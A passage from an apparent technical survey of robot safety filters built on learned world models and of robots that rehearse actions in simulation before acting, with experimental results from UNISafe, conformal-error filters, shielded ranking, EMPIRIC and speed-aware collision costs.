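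At every control step, the world model predicts the latent state that would follow the proposed action, and the filter looks up that state's safety value. If the value is above a small threshold, the robot takes the proposed action; otherwise it takes the backup policy's action. With a threshold of 0.1, the filter in the example would reject the pull, and the robot would let go of the block. The filter needs to predict only one step ahead because the safety value already accounts for later steps.

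V and the backup policy both come from imagined sequences, so errors in the world model carry over to them. If the model wrongly predicts that a car always returns to safe ground after entering a forbidden region, the filter learns to treat entering that region as harmless.

### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, guards against such errors by treating highly uncertain predictions as failures. Its surprise score, the Jensen–Rényi divergence, has the same structure as mutual information but uses Rényi entropy instead of Shannon entropy. Seo and colleagues chose Rényi entropy because one version of it has an exact formula for bell curves, so the controller needs much less sampling. Like mutual information, the score is lower when noise could explain the disagreement.

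UNISafe builds the score into the margin:

new margin = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

Here u is the score of the transition, ε is the threshold and κ is a positive constant. The margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or the score exceeds the threshold. Training on this margin also lowers the safety value of familiar states from which every path leads somewhere unfamiliar, and teaches the backup policy to steer back towards familiar states.

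Conformal calibration on whole trajectories sets the threshold. Seo and colleagues tested how much the choice of threshold matters with a simulated car, using training data that contained no failures. With the calibrated threshold, the safety value correctly classified 95 percent of unsafe states and 93 percent of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced accuracy on unsafe states to 43 percent, and lowering it by 0.3 reduced accuracy on safe states to 85 percent. They also tried density scores, and a filter based on a score for the predicted state alone recognised 56 percent of unsafe states, compared with 87 percent when the score included the action.

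A harder test used a simulated Franka arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Each filter supervised the same policy from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
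| UNISafe with a density score | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The second row is LatentSafe, an earlier filter that ignores uncertainty. UNISafe had fewer failures and slightly more successes than LatentSafe, but it replaced about five times as many actions. Caution alone did not produce the improvement. When Seo and colleagues trained two filters with generally pessimistic value estimates and no surprise score, the arm failed in 33 percent of trials with one and 41 percent with the other.

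The score in the last row includes aleatoric uncertainty, so it also rises when outcomes are merely random. The filter using this score had a failure rate 2 percentage points lower than UNISafe's, a difference within sampling error for 1,000 starts, but the arm left 28 percent of its tasks unfinished. If a success scores 1 and an unfinished task scores 0, this filter is the better choice only when a failure scores below −9, as it might with glass blocks but not with foam ones.

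Seo and colleagues then tested UNISafe on a real Jenga tower. A human operator could still tilt and work blocks loose, which takes precise movements, and the filter intervened when the operator's actions became erratic. For a repeatable comparison, they replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had each brought the tower down. The tower fell less often with UNISafe than with LatentSafe. Because all 50 sequences were failures, the replays measure how often a filter prevents a collapse, but not how often it would disrupt a pull that would have succeeded.

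The backup action can be unfamiliar too. Seo and colleagues therefore add a third outcome, in which the arm halts and asks for human help if the backup action's score is also above the threshold. In the Jenga set-up, when the target block's colour changed, the score stayed below the threshold and the filter kept working. When the scene looked very different from the training images, the arm halted. However, halting partway through a pull can itself be risky.

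### When the ensemble agrees and is wrong

UNISafe depends on the ensemble disagreeing wherever the world model is wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) built a case where the ensemble's models agreed on wrong predictions. They trained a world model on 1,500 simulated drives at normal speed, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The models had all learned the same normal speed, so their disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside it, and it stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

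Another filter, ACoFi, failed for a related reason. It adjusts its safety threshold when its estimate of an action's safety differs from an updated estimate made one step later. Both estimates came from training on the same wrong world model, so they agreed, and the difference stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone.

Cao and Bansal correct for the model's error by measuring it directly. After every step, the encoder turns the new camera image into a latent state, and the filter records how far that state is from the one the model predicted. These distances determine a radius around the next predicted state. The filter searches within that radius for the point with the lowest safety value and bases its decision on that point. If the predicted state has a value of 0.4 but a point within the radius has a value of 0.1, a filter with a threshold of 0.2 blocks the action.

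In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car sped up. The radius grew, the lowest value within it fell, and the backup policy steered the car away in time.

Adaptive conformal inference, a method that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published in 2021, sets the radius. The radius is the (1 − α) quantile of past errors, and α, which ordinary conformal prediction keeps fixed, changes after every step:

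new α = old α + λ × (target − miss)

The miss is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. Cao and Bansal used a target miss rate of 0.2 and a step size λ of 0.05. If α starts at 0.2, a miss lowers it to 0.16, which moves the radius from the 80th percentile of past errors to the 84th. An error inside the radius raises α by 0.01, so four of them cancel one miss, which keeps the long-run miss rate near one in five.

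This works even if the errors come from changing conditions, but the guarantee is loose for short tasks. With these settings, the miss rate after T steps can differ from the target by up to 17/T. Over 100 steps, which take less than seven seconds at 15 steps per second, the miss rate could be as high as 37 percent.

The method also caps the radius to keep the search away from latent states that match no real scene. The cap adds to the allowance for misses. With the real robot's settings, the combined guarantee for a 100-step task is that, with 75 percent probability, the error exceeds the radius on at most 62 percent of steps. This guarantee is weak and covers prediction errors, not accidents, so the main evidence for the method is its experimental results.

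### The 480 runs on a real arm

In the hardware test, a Franka arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and a run failed if the tomato landed outside. Cao and Bansal replayed recorded movements under three conditions. In the first, the movements were like those in the training data. In the second, the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan. In the third, the world model received camera images delayed by ten steps, or about two-thirds of a second. Each condition had 20 recordings of failures and 20 of successes. They tested four filters on all 120 recordings, for 480 runs.

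All four filters prevented many failures under ordinary conditions, but LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few in the forceful throws. UNISafe and the new filter did well in those throws, UNISafe because the jerk was not in its training data and the new filter because the prediction errors grew.

With the delay, the new filter still prevented a substantial number of failures, and the best of the other three prevented half as many. Cao and Bansal suggest that an old image still looks familiar, so the models in UNISafe's ensemble keep making similar predictions even as those predictions drift from the real scene. Each condition had 20 failed recordings, so the two filters differed by at most ten recordings.

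Cao and Bansal included the successful recordings, so they could check that a filter did not spoil good throws, which the Jenga replays could not show. Replays are also limited because the recorded movements continue as planned after the filter intervenes, whereas a real policy would react to the new situation.

In a simulated task with a live policy, an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When Cao and Bansal changed the world model's time step or delayed its images, UNISafe had the fewest failures of any filter, but the arm often stalled because UNISafe kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar and calling a backup policy that could not return the arm to familiar states. The new filter had more failures but also the highest success rate. Like UNISafe, it left more tasks unfinished than before the changes, partly because the task policy had never learned to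 resume after an interruption.

### Scores before the action and errors after it

The two filters use different kinds of surprise. UNISafe's score is a forecast, so it can flag an unfamiliar action before the robot tries it. Cao and Bansal, who describe their method as reactive, measure surprise after the robot acts. Their signal can reveal a mistake that every model in an ensemble shares, but only once the mistake has begun to show.

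It therefore cannot warn of the first unfamiliar action. In the slippery zone, the car travelled at the wrong speed for a few steps before it reached the obstacle, which gave the filter time to respond. The forceful throw also lasted several steps. If the arm cracks a glass block in a single step, there is no earlier error to learn from.

The filter starts cautiously, searching the largest radius the cap allows until it has recorded many errors. But this caution applies equally to every action, familiar or not, and it fades as the robot works. After several hundred accurate predictions on ordinary pulls, the radius will be small, so the filter will be at its most permissive when the robot first pulls from an odd angle.

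A controller could run both checks and block an action if either one flags it. That would catch the forceful throw before it begins and the slippery zone soon after entry. It would also produce the false alarms of both checks, and the vase experiment suggests that false alarms already leave many tasks unfinished. The extra computation is modest. Cao and Bansal's filter needs about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with about 17 for UNISafe, and an arm running at 15 steps per second has 67 milliseconds for each step.

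### Pessimism that stays plausible

Familiar actions can also have uncertain outcomes. When a robot slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, the egg may land properly or flip over, depending on oil that the cameras can't detect. UNISafe's score excludes this kind of randomness by design. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) trained a filter to account for it.

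The method adds a second network that alters the world model's predictions to make them as dangerous as possible. Conformal calibration sets two limits that keep the altered predictions plausible. Each altered prediction must stay close to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence and must not lead to a state unlike those in the training data. The filter then learns a safety value and a backup policy that are robust to these altered predictions.

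Seo and Bajcsy tested it on a simulated arm that tilts one block so that a second slides off it onto a third. The sliding block's mass and friction varied, and the arm was not given information about how they varied. The table gives results for one of the task policies over 2,000 trials.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 54% |
| Average prediction | 45% | 54% |
| Worst plausible prediction | 73% | 19% |
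| Worst prediction without the second limit | 0% | 43% |

The filter in the last row predicted that the block would fall in physically impossible ways, so it flagged danger everywhere. When Seo and Bajcsy repeated the experiment with fixed mass and friction, the arm using it had almost no failures and no successes, so this filter would have been the best in the experiment by failure rate alone.

The filter's accuracy also depends on the limit set on the size of the alteration. In a simulated driving task with random sideways drift, the filter with the calibrated limit wrongly flagged 2 percent of safe states and missed 7 percent of unsafe ones. Halving the limit raised the share of unsafe states missed to 27 percent, and doubling it raised the share of safe states flagged to 73 percent.

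The method reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 percent on a real arm serving fried eggs from a spatula with three different surfaces. It addresses outcomes that the world model already predicts as possible, so it would not help with the slippery zone, where the model's predictions did not include the higher speed.

### How many safe actions a filter refuses

Some false alarms come from a badly chosen threshold, but others are unavoidable because the latent state leaves out relevant information. If an encoder gives a loose block and a load-bearing one the same latent state, a filter that uses only that state must reject both pulls to prevent the dangerous one.

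In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) sort recorded actions into cells of similar latent states and similar actions. They then measure the overlap, which is the share of safe actions that are in a cell with at least one dangerous action. Suppose one cell holds 40 safe pulls and one that topples the tower, and the only other cell holds 60 safe pulls. The overlap is 40 out of 100. To stop every recorded dangerous pull, a filter that gives one answer per cell must also refuse at least those 40 safe pulls.

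Mootz and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated maze where a planner steers a ball towards a goal. An extra block stands at a random place in the maze, visible to the camera but absent from the readings of the ball's position and speed. If the filter rejects an action, the ball brakes. They compared three sources for the latent state and set each filter to accept about 2 percent of dangerous actions.

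| Source of the latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block collisions let through | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

At the same miss rate, one filter refused about half as many safe actions as the other two. The planner also reached 72 percent of its goals with no filter, but 37 percent of episodes ended against a wall and 11 percent against the block. With the separate encoder, those figures were 6 percent and 1 percent. With the filter on the ordinary world model, only 1 percent of episodes ended against a wall, largely because the ball stopped short of its goal in 61 percent of them.

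The block explains much of the difference. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The world model's latent state was nearly identical within every pair, so its filter rejected both pushes in 484 pairs and accepted both in the other 116. The block was visible in the camera image, but the encoder had learned to predict the ball's movement and had discarded the information about the block.

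The filter could still meet its 2 percent limit because the limit applies only on average, as does the bound on false alarms, and most of the dangerous actions involved walls.

The filter refused many more safe actions as the permitted miss rate fell. With the ordinary world model, lowering the limit from 20 percent to 2 percent and then to 0.2 percent raised the share of safe actions refused from 4 percent to 30 percent and then to 67 percent. With the separate encoder, the share rose from 4 percent to 16 percent and then to 28 percent at the same limits.

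The filters in this study were classifiers trained on labelled dangers. They did not compute surprise scores, and they were tested in a single simulated maze. The argument still applies to UNISafe, because a score computed from a latent state and an action can't distinguish two scenes that the encoder maps to the same latent state. UNISafe also uses safety labels to help train its world model, as in the second row, although its encoder and tasks were different.

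### Keeping learned rankings apart from fixed limits

A learned filter can be wrong about what is dangerous, so some designers leave the final decision to rules with no learned components. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), who work for a Chinese robotics company, propose a clear division between the learned filter and such rules.

A policy, a planner or a library of skills proposes up to 16 short movements. A world model predicts the next two seconds of each one, and other networks estimate its progress on the task, its risks of collision, failure and getting stuck, and the uncertainty of those estimates. The system ranks the movements by a weighted sum of these figures. A high surprise score lowers a movement's rank but does not rule it out, so the system responds to surprise by choosing another candidate.

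A separate shield then applies eight fixed checks based on the particular robot's geometry and limits, including whether the movement stays clear of mapped obstacles, respects the joint limits and leaves enough room to stop. The robot carries out the highest-ranked movement that passes all eight. If none passes, it brakes. If that isn't enough, it retraces its last movements, then tries a wider set of candidates, and finally asks a person for help.

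Zhong and colleagues considered giving collisions a very large penalty in the ranking instead of using a separate shield. They rejected this because a model that underestimates the risk enough can still rank a dangerous movement first, however large the penalty. A separate shield enforces the limits even when the world model is wrong or unavailable.

The design was tested in LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated manipulation tasks, with 600 episodes per version. It was not run on a real robot.

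| Version | Succeeded | Collided | Got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% |
| Shield only | 55% | 4% | 17% |
| Ranking only | 59% | 9% | 10% |
| Ranking and shield | 62% | 3% | 9% |

The full system's success rate was 7 points higher than that of the shield alone, which is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.014). Its 3-point advantage over ranking alone could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.29), as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. Adding the shield to the ranking cut collisions from 9 to 3 percent, far more than chance would explain by the same test, while adding the ranking to the shield cut them only from 4 to 3 percent. In this experiment, the shield's fixed limits prevented most of the collisions, and the learned ranking mainly helped the robot finish its task.

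Their collision prediction results are harder to interpret. They report that when both predictors were set to catch 90 percent of collisions, theirs missed 14 percent and a simpler one missed 21 percent, but each should have missed about 10 percent. They explain that they set the thresholds on one part of the data and measured the misses on another, but that would not account for the 88 percent miss rate they give for random guessing.

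The division also lets the robot apply the shield at every step and use a ranking whenever one is ready, because the shield takes 14 milliseconds on the robot's own computer, while a full ranking takes 590.

Fixed limits are only as good as the description of the robot and its surroundings. Zhong and colleagues mention a transparent obstacle that the depth sensor misses, a load that lengthens the stopping distance, and a person who moves into the robot's path after the check. In each case, a movement could pass all eight checks and still do harm.

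## Robot experiments that try the action in simulation first

A safety filter can stop a doubtful action, but it can't test whether the action would have worked. Researchers have also built robots that try some actions in a simulator and use the results to choose their real actions. These robots differ mainly in their rule for when to simulate.

### A planner that marks actions for simulation

An engineer can decide in advance which actions need a simulation. In *Integrating Physics-Based Prediction with Semantic Plan Execution Monitoring*, Rockel, Konečný and colleagues (2015) had a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, carry a pepper mill on a tray from a restaurant counter to a table. If the robot drives too fast, the mill may fall over. The robot's planner turns a task into a list of actions, and they added an action called "imagine", which specifies a later action and the settings to try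 for it. In this task, it specified the drive to the table, with a fast setting of 0.55 metres per second and a slow setting of 0.30.

The drive comes late in the plan, so its starting situation doesn't exist when the plan begins. A monitoring program predicts this situation by applying the expected effects of the earlier actions, which puts the simulated robot at the counter with the mill already on its tray. Separate computers then simulate the drive at the two speeds while the real robot continues with the earlier actions.

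During each simulated drive, the software checks the mill's tilt about 20 times a second. A reading counts as 1 if the mill is steady, 10 if it is shaking and 100 if it has tilted by 29 degrees or more. The confidence in a setting is 1 divided by the average of these values. In the test, the robot drove slowly because the slow drive had no shaking readings and a confidence of 1.00, compared with 12 shaking readings and a confidence of 0.87 for the fast drive. Without the simulations, the robot used the fast setting, and the mill toppled in one of four experiments. Rockel and colleagues did not measure how many real trials the method saves.

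They also simulated about five hours of driving at each setting. The mill toppled on average once every 44 seconds at the fast setting and once every 193 seconds at the slow one. A 32-second fast drive would therefore finish without toppling about half the time, so one simulated success is weak evidence that the fast setting is safe. Counting the shaking as well gives more evidence, because at the fast setting it was about 30 times as common as toppling.

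Under this rule, the robot simulates every drive that the engineer has marked and no other actions. It doesn't use a surprise score, so how familiar the route is or how strange the action is makes no difference.

### Returning to a cheaper simulator

A learning algorithm can make the choice instead. *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Fidelity Simulators* (Cutler, Walsh and How, 2014) describes a chain of simulators, with the one that takes the fewest resources to run at the bottom and the real world at the top. A small remote-controlled car had to lap a track quickly by choosing a radius and a speed for each segment. The bottom simulator assumed that the car follows any path perfectly, and the next one modelled wheel slip.

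At each level, the algorithm either predicts the result of an action or reports that it doesn't know. On the real car, for example, it counted a result as known after three tries. Two rules move it along the chain:

- It moves up a level after a long enough run of states in which it already knew the results.
- It moves down a level when it is about to take an action whose result is unknown in the simulator below, provided it has learned something new at the current level. In the experiments, it waited for several such cases before moving.

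If tight, fast turns work best in the bottom simulator but make the real car spin out, the algorithm returns to the simulator, replaces the predictions for those turns with the real results, and searches there for the next best line. An algorithm that could only move up the chain would have to search for a better line on the real car. The simulator doesn't need to model a spin well, because the search only has to avoid it.

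Averaged over three runs, the car needed 35 percent fewer real steps with this method than with one that could only move up. Both methods reached laps of just under 3.7 seconds. In a simpler version, the car kept one radius and two speeds for a whole run, which gave 125 combinations. In that version, this method needed fewer than half as many real trials as the one-way method. Trying every combination twice on the real car would have taken 250 trials.

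The method requires optimistic simulators, which never undervalue an action by more than a set margin. If a simulator wrongly rated a good action as bad, the car might never try it. But an optimistic simulator can also overrate dangerous actions, so the danger may only become apparent when the real car tries them. Cutler and colleagues prove a limit on the number of steps taken, but not on the damage. A model car that spins out can be returned to the start with a penalty, but a tower of glass blocks can't be restored after it falls and breaks.

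Ryou, Wang and Karaman later extended the approach to faster machines in *Multi-fidelity reinforcement learning for time-optimal quadrotor re-planning*, which uses it to train a planner for high-speed drone flight.

### Information per second

The car's rule depends on what is known and unknown, and it doesn't weigh how much could be learned from a particular trial against how long the trial takes. Marco, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) made that comparison in *Virtual vs. Real*, where they tuned two settings of a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. A simulated trial took about 1 second and a real one 30 seconds. Each trial produced a penalty score, which was higher if the cart and pole strayed further or the motor worked harder.

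Their model treats the real cost of a pair of settings as a sum:

real cost = simulated cost + simulator error

Both terms are uncertain. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an uncertainty for every setting, including untried ones, represents each term. A simulated trial provides information only about the simulated cost, while a real trial provides information about the sum. The program then picks the trial with the highest value of

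expected information about the best settings / time taken

The program divides the information expected from each trial by the time the trial takes. Without this division it would never simulate, because a real trial is always more informative. A real trial takes 30 seconds and a simulated one takes 1 second, so the program runs a real trial only when it should provide more than 30 times as much information. For example, if the best real trial should provide 0.9 bits, it is worth 0.03 bits per second. The program simulates if the best simulated trial should provide 0.05 bits, but runs the real trial once the next simulation should provide only 0.02 bits. In one run, the program made its first real trial at the tenth step and its second at the fourteenth.

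Over ten runs, the method used an average of 2.7 real trials and 11.9 simulated ones, while a version that used only real trials needed 3.5. By the times above, simulation shortened the average run only from 105 seconds to 93. It improved the controllers more: their average cost was 33 percent lower, and in four of its ten runs, the version without simulation found no controller that kept the pole up.

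Marco and colleagues note that a trial's effort could include wear on the machine, but in their experiment every real trial had the same effort, and the system switched to a safe default controller if the pole began to fall. On a machine that a bad setting could break, the effort assigned to a trial would have to rise with its predicted harm. Otherwise the rule would favour a dangerous trial whenever it was informative.

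### Simulation and the penalty for failure

*Leveraging Multiple Environments for Learning and Decision Making* (Suárez-Hernández, Gaugry and colleagues, 2020) tests how the benefit of simulation changes with the stakes. Its robot removes the circuit board from a hard drive by levering, shaking or sucking it out. The robot stores what it has learned in MENID rules, which list the possible outcomes of each action, with separate counts for the simulator and the real robot.

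At each step, the algorithm selects the action with the highest expected reward. It then calculates how far the simulated success rate could plausibly be from its true value, given the number of simulated attempts so far. If the possible error exceeds a threshold, such as 1 percentage point, the robot simulates the action for up to 20 seconds and then chooses again. If it chooses an action it has just simulated, the robot executes that action to avoid endless testing.

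The algorithm combines the two sets of counts, giving each simulated attempt a weight that shrinks as real experience grows:

weight = 10 / √(1 + real attempts)

Suppose an action succeeded in 90 of 100 simulations but in only one of three real attempts. Each simulated trial has a weight of 5, so the combined estimate is (1 + 5 × 90) / (3 + 5 × 100), or 90 percent. After 99 real attempts with 33 successes, the weight is 1 and the estimate is still 62 percent. A misleading simulator can therefore dominate the estimate for a long time. The error threshold doesn't prevent this, because more simulations make the simulated success rate more precise without making the simulator more realistic.

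Suárez-Hernández and colleagues ran the method on a real WAM arm with a coarse and a detailed version of the simulator. Each success earned 1 point, and they varied the penalty for failure. With no penalty, simulation mostly wasted time, and the robot earned points much faster without it. With penalties of 5 and 10 points, simulating first avoided a series of early losses, although with the 5-point penalty the robot earned points slowly when it used the detailed simulator. They report scores over an hour but do not count the real trials that simulation saved.

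These results match the theory that simulation is worthwhile when the penalty for failure is high. However, the algorithm's switching rule depends only on uncertainty, so the robot kept simulating even when failure carried no penalty.

### Rehearsing in a simulator that the robot extends

All these methods start with a simulator an engineer built. If it leaves out something important, such as the wind from a fan, no number of simulations will reveal it. *EMPIRIC* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that adds the missing parts itself. It uses a language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, to write code for a mechanism that the physics engine lacks, such as glue that sets over time. A fitting program then estimates a range of plausible values for each unknown number in the code, such as the setting time, by replaying recorded actions in the simulator and comparing the results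 with what happened.

To test a plan, the agent draws 16 sets of values from these ranges and simulates the plan with each. It estimates the plan's chance of success as the share of simulations that succeed. The language model then judges, without a fixed threshold, whether the best plan's share is high enough. If it is, the agent carries out the plan. Otherwise, the agent revises the plan or runs an experiment.

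The agent ranks possible experiments by the mutual information between the unknown values and a yes-or-no result, such as whether two glued blocks rise together. Ensemble methods use the same measure of disagreement, but with separately trained networks instead of sets of values. After each movement on the real task, the agent checks whether the expected result occurred. If it didn't, the plan stops by default, and the agent can change the plan, the values or the code.

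Liang and colleagues tested the agent on five tasks: toppling dominoes in a chain, gluing blocks into a bridge, floating a box on balloons, boiling water, and blowing a ball to a target. A simulator with hidden mechanisms stood in for the real world. Each version had five runs per task, and a run counted as solved only if the agent completed both its training and test tasks.

| Version | Runs solved, out of 25 |
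|---|---|
| EMPIRIC | 25 |
| Given the true physics | 25 |
| EMPIRIC without explicit uncertainty | 21 |
| EMPIRIC without the fitting program | 20 |
| Writes its own simulator from scratch | 16 |
| Acts without a supplied simulator | 16 |
| Given the scene and engine code only | 14 |

On every task, EMPIRIC also needed fewer steps in the stand-in world to solve 60 percent of its runs than did any of the last three versions that reached that rate.

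Uncertainty mattered most in the balloon task, where a released balloon can't be clipped back and bursts if it touches the ceiling. EMPIRIC solved all five runs, while the version without the fitting program solved two and the version without explicit uncertainty solved three. All five failures were burst balloons. In one, the agent released the balloon after a simulation predicted 15 millimetres of clearance, although its earlier predictions had been off by more than that. EMPIRIC used its record of past errors to reject a release with a small margin. On the boiling and fan tasks, both reduced versions solved every run, and some needed fewer steps than the full system, because cautious choices such as a lower fill level worked without precise estimates.

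The real test used a Franka arm, a fan and two dominoes of unknown mass. The arm first aimed a two-second gust at each domino. The green one stayed upright and the grey one fell and slid. The goal was then to land the heavier, green domino in a patch farther from the fan. The simulations predicted that the wind alone would not get it there, so the arm placed the grey domino upwind to knock it over. The agent predicted that the green domino would slide 10.1 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 2.3, and in a single run it slid 9.9. The prediction depended on an assumed upper limit for the green domino's mass, because the domino hadn't moved in the first gust and so there was no evidence of how heavy it could be.

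Sixteen rehearsals are also too few to rule out a small risk. Even if the simulator is perfect and every rehearsal succeeds, the true failure rate could be as high as 17 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Showing that it is below 1 percent would take about 300 rehearsals without a failure.

The draws also share one program, so an error in it can affect all of them. In the code from the real run, the wind's force changes with time but not with distance from the fan. The arm had tested both dominoes at 25 centimetres and then placed them at 20 and 37.5. If the wind had weakened sharply over that distance, every rehearsal would have contained the same error. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates don't cover uncertainty about the program itself and that they did not test the estimates' calibration.

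### Ranking several imagined futures

Other recent systems try actions in a learned model first. A world action model generates actions together with a video of their expected results. *World-Coherent Decoding* (2026) has such a model generate several candidates, then ranks them by how plausible the video is and how stable the process that generates the action is. After the robot acts, the system compares the new camera image with the predicted one. The mismatch is the observed surprise, and the system uses it to train a small network that predicts the mismatch for later candidates.

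On the harder version of a simulated benchmark, the method raised the average success rate by 5.1 percentage points, and by 16.4 points on one group of tasks. The gain came from the ranking, since generating more candidates alone did not produce it. Even the top-ranked candidate can be a poor action, and a robot that always executes it never declines to act.

The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) describes AHEAD, which also measures how uncertain a prediction is, by predicting the future five times and taking the variance among the results. Like other scores computed from one model's samples, this variance does not necessarily rise where the model lacks data.

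### Ranking policies and predicting one outcome

An engineer can use a simulator to find out which of two policies works better overall, but a controller needs a prediction of whether the next action will succeed, which is harder. Suppose a policy succeeds in 70 percent of real attempts and 70 percent of simulated ones, but the simulated result of an attempt is unrelated to its real result. The simulator gives the correct success rate for the policy, but an action that succeeds in simulation still has a 70 percent chance of working, the same as if it had not been simulated.

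The PR2's timings show that a simulation can rank actions correctly even when its exact predictions are wrong. Rockel and colleagues timed eight drives, 20 times each, in simulation and on the real robot. Sorting the drives by average duration gives the same order in both, but the simulated averages were off by as much as 14 percent. They didn't compare simulated and real results for toppling, the outcome that mattered. In Marco and colleagues' work, the simulated costs were systematically lower than the real ones. A constant error of that kind wouldn't change which setting ranks best, but it could make a bad setting appear to meet a fixed safety limit.

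A simulator's level of detail can also change its predictions. Suárez-Hernández and colleagues varied the number of points in their three-dimensional models of a hard drive and compared the results with those of the most detailed version. For levering, the coarser models often produced different outcomes, even with the same physics engine.

*EVO-WAM* (2026) reports figures for single action sequences. Its video model proposes actions along with a video of the expected result, and the two can disagree. In one case the video showed a stapler reaching a scale, but the proposed actions left the stapler on the table when run in a simulator. A separate network therefore infers the actions from the video and compares them with the proposed ones. The table covers 197 proposals whose videos a vision-language model had already accepted.

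| Consistency check | Succeeded in the simulator | Failed in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 92 | 15 |
| Rejected | 42 | 48 |

Actions that passed the check succeeded 86 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent of all actions. The check caught 76 percent of failures (48 of 63) and wrongly rejected 31 percent of successes (42 of 134). That catch rate would exceed the break-even rate in the earlier invented example, even after allowing for the extra false rejections. But the outcomes come from a simulator, and some of the failures may be artefacts of its physics, so the figures don't show how the check would perform on a real robot.

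A similar check in *MEND* did no better than chance, but its world model received the action as an input. In *EVO-WAM*, the model generates both the video and the actions, so the two can more easily mismatch.

### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

A small number of real trials can correct a simulated success rate. One method is a control variate, which uses a cheap measurement to reduce the noise in an expensive one. An engineer runs some real trials, simulates the same trials, and then simulates many more:

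corrected rate = real rate + (simulated rate over all trials − simulated rate over the matched trials)

Suppose 12 of 20 real trials succeed (60 percent), and 15 of the 20 matched simulations succeed (75 percent). Over 1,000 simulations, the success rate is 80 percent. The matched trials were slightly harder than usual, so the corrected estimate is 60 + (80 − 75), or 65 percent. If the simulator is always too optimistic by the same amount, that bias cancels out in the subtraction.

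The benefit depends on how closely simulated and real results agree trial by trial. With enough simulations and the best weighting of the correction, a correlation of 0.8 makes 20 real trials as informative as about 56, while a correlation of 0.3 makes them as informative as about 22. *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (Liu et al., 2026) applies the same principle to training a policy with data from a simulator that takes little compute. The correction improves the estimate of an average, but it can't show whether the next unfamiliar pull will be among the 65 percent that succeed.

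For a single action, a second simulator with different information can help. *One Prior, Two Dynamics* (2026) compares a learned video model, which starts from a real photograph, with a physics simulation that Claude Opus 5.5 rebuilds from the robot's camera image. The physics simulation simplifies details such as the shape of a pan, while the video model keeps them. For one grasp, the physics simulation predicted that the robot would lift a salt shaker, and the video model predicted that the shaker would stay on the table. Only carrying out the grasp would show which prediction is right, but the disagreement is a reason to check it. Agreement is less informative, because both predictions depend on the same camera view.

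### Time to simulate and time to act

The PR2's simulator ran at about 0.4 times real speed, so simulating the fast drive took 76 seconds and simulating the slow drive took 110. This was acceptable because the whole job took 384 seconds and the robot had other actions to complete before the drive. The simulations would have been too slow for a decision needed within a second. If they had finished late, the robot would have used the fast setting by default. A slow default would have been safer.

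EMPIRIC needs much more computation. A typical run used 424 simulations and took 107 minutes, compared with 64 minutes for the version without a supplied simulator. In the simulated tests, the world did not change while the agent computed. On a real bench, a ball that is already rolling would keep rolling during the computation, so this kind of rehearsal suits situations that stay stable until the robot acts.

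Engineers can also finish all the simulations before the robot starts work. *RESET* (2026) builds a simulated scene from one demonstration, has a language model write and improve a control program there, and then freezes the program. The real robot estimates where the objects are and runs the same code, with no further calls to the language model. This removes the delay and makes failures easier to trace. But if the robot encounters a situation that the simulations didn't cover, it can't test a new plan in simulation first.

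## Robot experiments that act more slowly, gently or in smaller steps

A robot that has no time for a simulation, or no simulator it can trust, can try a smaller version of the real action. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) tested this on a drone and a model car. Each vehicle learned from its own crashes which movements end in a collision, and the researchers aimed to keep those crashes slow.

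### A collision cost that depends on speed

A neural network takes a small greyscale camera image and a planned series of velocity commands, and returns a number f. The logistic function L(f) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)) turns f into a chance of collision. Kahn and colleagues compute f many times with slightly different networks and raise the estimate where the answers vary:

cautious chance of collision = L(average f + λ × standard deviation of f)

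The planner then looks for the commands with the lowest total cost:

total cost = task cost + cautious chance of collision × w × speed²

The task cost penalises departures from a target speed. The designer chooses λ and w. The penalty squares the speed, so it grows with the energy of an impact.

Suppose the target is 1.6 metres per second, the task cost is the squared difference from that target, λ is 1 and w is 2. The best speed is then 1.6 / (1 + w × chance), where chance is the cautious chance of collision. This has the same form as Brainard's attenuation. In a familiar corridor, f has an average of −3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the chance is 7.6 percent and the best speed is 1.39 metres per second. In an unfamiliar corridor with the same average but a standard deviation of 3, the chance rises to 50 percent and the best speed falls to 0.8 metres per second. A crash at 0.8 metres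 per second has about a third of the energy of one at 1.39.

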